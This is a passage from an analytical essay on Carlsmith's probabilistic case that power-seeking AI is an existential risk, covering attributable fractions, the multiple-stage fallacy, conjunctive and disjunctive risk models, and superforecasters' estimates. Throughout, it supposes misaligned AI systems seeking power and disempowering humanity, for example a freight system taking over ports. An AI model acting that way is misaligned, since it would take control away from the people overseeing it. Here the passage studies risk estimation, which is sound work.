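Carlsmith's numbers don't determine the size of this difference. If the chance of disempowerment after a failure were 55% with weak institutions and 6.25% with strong ones, the figures for premises 4 and 5 would still be 65% and 40%, but causing a failure would lead to disempowerment only about 31% of the time. If institutions made no difference after a failure, the chance of disempowerment would be 40% whether we observed a failure or caused one. To choose between these possibilities, we would need to know how institutions affect both failure and disempowerment, and no premise is about institutions.

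The example also assumes that a failure leaves the institutions as they were. A failure that frightened people into strengthening them would lower the chance of disempowerment further.

On Carlsmith's wording, preventing all large failures would reduce the probability of premise 5 to zero, because the power-seeking that disempowers humanity has to be the same power-seeking that caused those failures. But this doesn't explain how to prevent the failures, just as knowing that a house can't burn down if fire damage never exceeds $50,000 doesn't explain how to prevent the fire.

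### Attributable fractions

An attributable fraction comes closer to measuring the effect of a cause, since it is the share of the risk that would disappear if we removed one component. Calculating it requires assumptions that Carlsmith did not make.

Suppose that his 5.1% is the risk of existential catastrophe from the rebuilt set of components. For the other routes, add 1.5 percentage points, the middle of the range he suggested. The total risk is then 6.6%. If we remove a component that appears only in the rebuilt set, the 1.5 points remain, so the attributable fraction is

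(6.6 − 1.5) / 6.6 ≈ 77%

The calculation gives the same answer for misaligned objectives, access to the world and weak defences, however likely each was to be present, because the set is incomplete if any one of them is missing.

The attributable fractions of the five named slices add up to 386%. Attributable fractions can overlap, so their sum has no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland describe an argument about cancer that went wrong because people overlooked this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in an unpublished paper that exposures at work might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left for work, even though some of those percentages, such as those for smoking and alcohol, overlapped. Similarly, if misaligned objectives account for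 77% of the risk, weak defences can still account for more than 23%.

The 77% holds only if the other routes share no components with the rebuilt set. Some of Carlsmith's exceptions probably do share components. If researchers build a dangerous system out of curiosity, it still needs the wrong objectives and a way to act on the world. Removing either would therefore prevent more than 77% of the risk, and a component that appeared in every route would have a fraction of 100%.

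We have also assumed that no other route replaces a blocked one, which has the opposite effect on the figure. If engineers stop the freight system from taking over the ports, a different system may succeed two years later, and the true reduction in risk would then be smaller than 77%.

Removing an upstream cause, such as strong incentives, would not necessarily also cut the risk by 77%. Every catastrophe in the 5.1% happens in a future with strong incentives, because premise 2 requires it, but some of those catastrophes would have happened without the incentives. For example, a laboratory might have built and released the same system out of curiosity, without any prospect of profit. The 5.1% includes such catastrophes, which an attributable fraction should exclude.

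Treating a stage as a component inflates the sum. Disempowerment, if we add it to the list, has an attributable fraction of 100%, because preventing it prevents every catastrophe of this kind. That is higher than the fraction for any of the real components, and it raises the sum to 486%. We could then split disempowerment into "people lose half of their power" and "people lose the rest", which would add another 100 percentage points without finding another cause.

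Even a correct attributable fraction can change over time. Rothman and Greenland point out that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. In their cancer figures, smoking adds 3 cases per 100,000 person-years among people who don't drink and 9 among people who do. If everyone gave up alcohol, smoking would look like a much weaker cause, although it would act on the body just as before. Similarly, misaligned objectives would lead to fewer takeovers in a world where most ports and power stations had kept their manual controls.

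### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of Carlsmith's method argue that multiplying many conditional probabilities tends to give too low an answer, an error that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

As a rule of thumb, Soares suggests that people trying to seem reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will choose probabilities near 50%, so the product will be near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

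His own probabilities for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then chose numbers for the six premises without much thought, and got 69%. Dropping premise 2 should have made no difference, since he had given it a probability of 100%. He took the lower figure as a sign that he had committed the fallacy himself.

Carlsmith's results went the other way: his longer list of premises gave a slightly higher overall probability than the shorter one. This is weak evidence that the number of premises was not what kept his estimate low. It is weak because he had tried to make his numbers consistent, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises by the time he wrote the shorter version.

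The more serious problem is that people may not adjust the later probabilities enough when they assume that the earlier premises are true. Soares argues that if the first few steps of a prediction have already come true, whatever led someone to predict them was probably right about something. The later probabilities should therefore be much higher than they would be on their own.

Suppose a theory about AI is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true. If it is wrong, each has a 30% chance. Each premise by itself then has a probability of 60%, but they should look more and more likely as we go down the list:

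| Premise | By itself | Given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| first | 60% | 60% |
| second | 60% | 75% |
| third | 60% | 84% |
| product | 21.6% | 37.8% |

Someone who forgets to update gets 21.6%, when the correct answer is 37.8%.

Each of these premises is evidence that the theory is right, and the theory makes the others more credible, but no premise causes another. If somebody *made* the first premise true, the second would still have a probability of 60%. So premises can be strongly correlated in an estimate even if the things they describe have no causal connection.

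Carlsmith accepted the general point, and some of the possible links he gave between the premises are of this kind. He said the difficulty of alignment seems to have little real connection with when advanced AI arrives or how well civilisation responds to the problem. The best link he could find between them was the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about things in general. Other links are causal. For example, incompetent institutions may make people more likely both to deploy a dangerous system and to fail to stop it.

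Carlsmith thinks a good argument turns such a link into a premise of its own. Soares had accused the forecaster Nate Silver of committing the fallacy, and Carlsmith used Donald Trump's chance of winning a presidential nomination to show how to avoid it. If the chance depends mainly on whether Trump is a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should ask about that directly. This resembles VanderWeele and Robins's requirement that a causal graph include the common causes of the factors on it.

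The fallacy seems most likely to have affected Carlsmith's estimate at premises 4 and 5. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, premise 5 is true in most futures where premise 4 is true, and 40% is too low. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to make the connection stronger. When two premises are stages of a single event, the later one is often very likely once the earlier one is true, so an estimator who treats them as independent will get too low a product.

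### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Some predictions do depend on a long list of premises. Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Several unlikely things must happen for this to come true, so multiplying their probabilities is the right way to see how improbable it is. He thinks the power-seeking argument needs at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives by 2070, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it and lose everything.

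The number of steps in an argument also does not determine whether its conclusion is likely. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* gives the example of ten conditions that each have a probability of 99%. If each probability is conditional on the previous conditions holding, all ten will hold about 90% of the time.

The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two ways to describe the danger. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, because all six conditions must be true. Soares's model is disjunctive, because any one of several conditions can cause an existential catastrophe. He also thinks survival is conjunctive. In an example with numbers he says aren't his own, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%) and the researchers are competent about alignment (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%.

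Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether survival requires all three. People might have less than 20 years and still survive, or researchers who aren't very competent might solve a fairly easy version of the problem.

The sufficient-cause model has room for both descriptions. The components within one pie form a conjunction, and the pies themselves form a disjunction. Avoiding the outcome then requires *every* pie to have a slice missing:

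no catastrophe = (set 1 incomplete) and (set 2 incomplete) and ...

If there is only one pie, one missing slice is enough for survival, which is then fairly easy to achieve. If there are ten independent pies and each has a 10% chance of being completed, the chance that none is completed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Whether the danger is mainly conjunctive or disjunctive therefore depends on how many pies there are, how likely each is to be completed, and how many slices they share. If every pie shared a slice, people could block them all by removing it.

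Restating the argument in positive terms doesn't settle this. Carlsmith's appendix includes versions about avoiding catastrophe, which put the probability of avoiding it at about 95%. He wrote them to counter the feeling that it is more respectable to be sceptical of any claim. Soares replied that they don't help with the multiple-stage fallacy, because they describe the same single route to catastrophe and the same chances of escaping it.

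Another reviewer of the report objected that its premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system or group of systems will take over. The reviewer wanted them to ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which *nobody* deploys a system that could take over, much as a board game player aims for a winning position instead of just avoiding the next loss. Such a state may be hard to reach with many developers, as the earlier example of 50 developers with a 2% failure rate suggests. Carlsmith agreed that reaching it matters, but he thought a broader focus on winning would also bring in questions outside his subject, such as whether people misuse AI systems that work as intended.

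This objection concerns how many chances there are to complete a pie. If fifty developers each risk deploying a misaligned system, the slice for misaligned objectives has fifty chances to be filled. That is a reason to raise the estimate, particularly for premises 3 and 4, but it doesn't add a new component.

### The superforecasters' estimates

The forecasters who rated the premises for Good Judgment disagreed with Carlsmith about every one of them, though not always in the direction one might expect. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their median probabilities as of May 2023:

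| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. feasibility | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| 4. high-impact power-seeking | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

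The product of the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises is twice Carlsmith's. They were more inclined than he was to accept the upstream causes, namely that people will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find them hard to align. They were more skeptical than he was about what would happen next.

Shares of the logarithm are a poor measure of causal importance. Alignment difficulty has a share of only 9% in the superforecasters' estimate, compared with 31% in Carlsmith's, even though they gave it a higher probability than he did. Its share is small because they doubted premises 4 and 5 so much more, which doesn't mean they thought alignment difficulty mattered less. They could agree completely with Carlsmith about how a misaligned system might take over, but think that people would usually stop it.

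The product of the forecasters' medians for the six premises is 0.2%, but their median estimate of the probability that all six are true was 1%, about five times as much. The multiple-stage fallacy is one possible explanation. The organisers were concerned about it and asked the forecasters whether multiplying their numbers gave a different answer from estimating the total directly.

Another possibility is that the product of several medians can differ from everybody's actual opinion. Suppose three forecasters rate two premises:

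| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Cara | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But two of the three forecasters think there is a 10% chance that both premises are true, so the median for both together is 10%. The two figures differ even though no forecaster has committed a fallacy. The 1% that the superforecasters gave for all six premises together is therefore a better guide to what they believed than the 0.2% from multiplying their medians.
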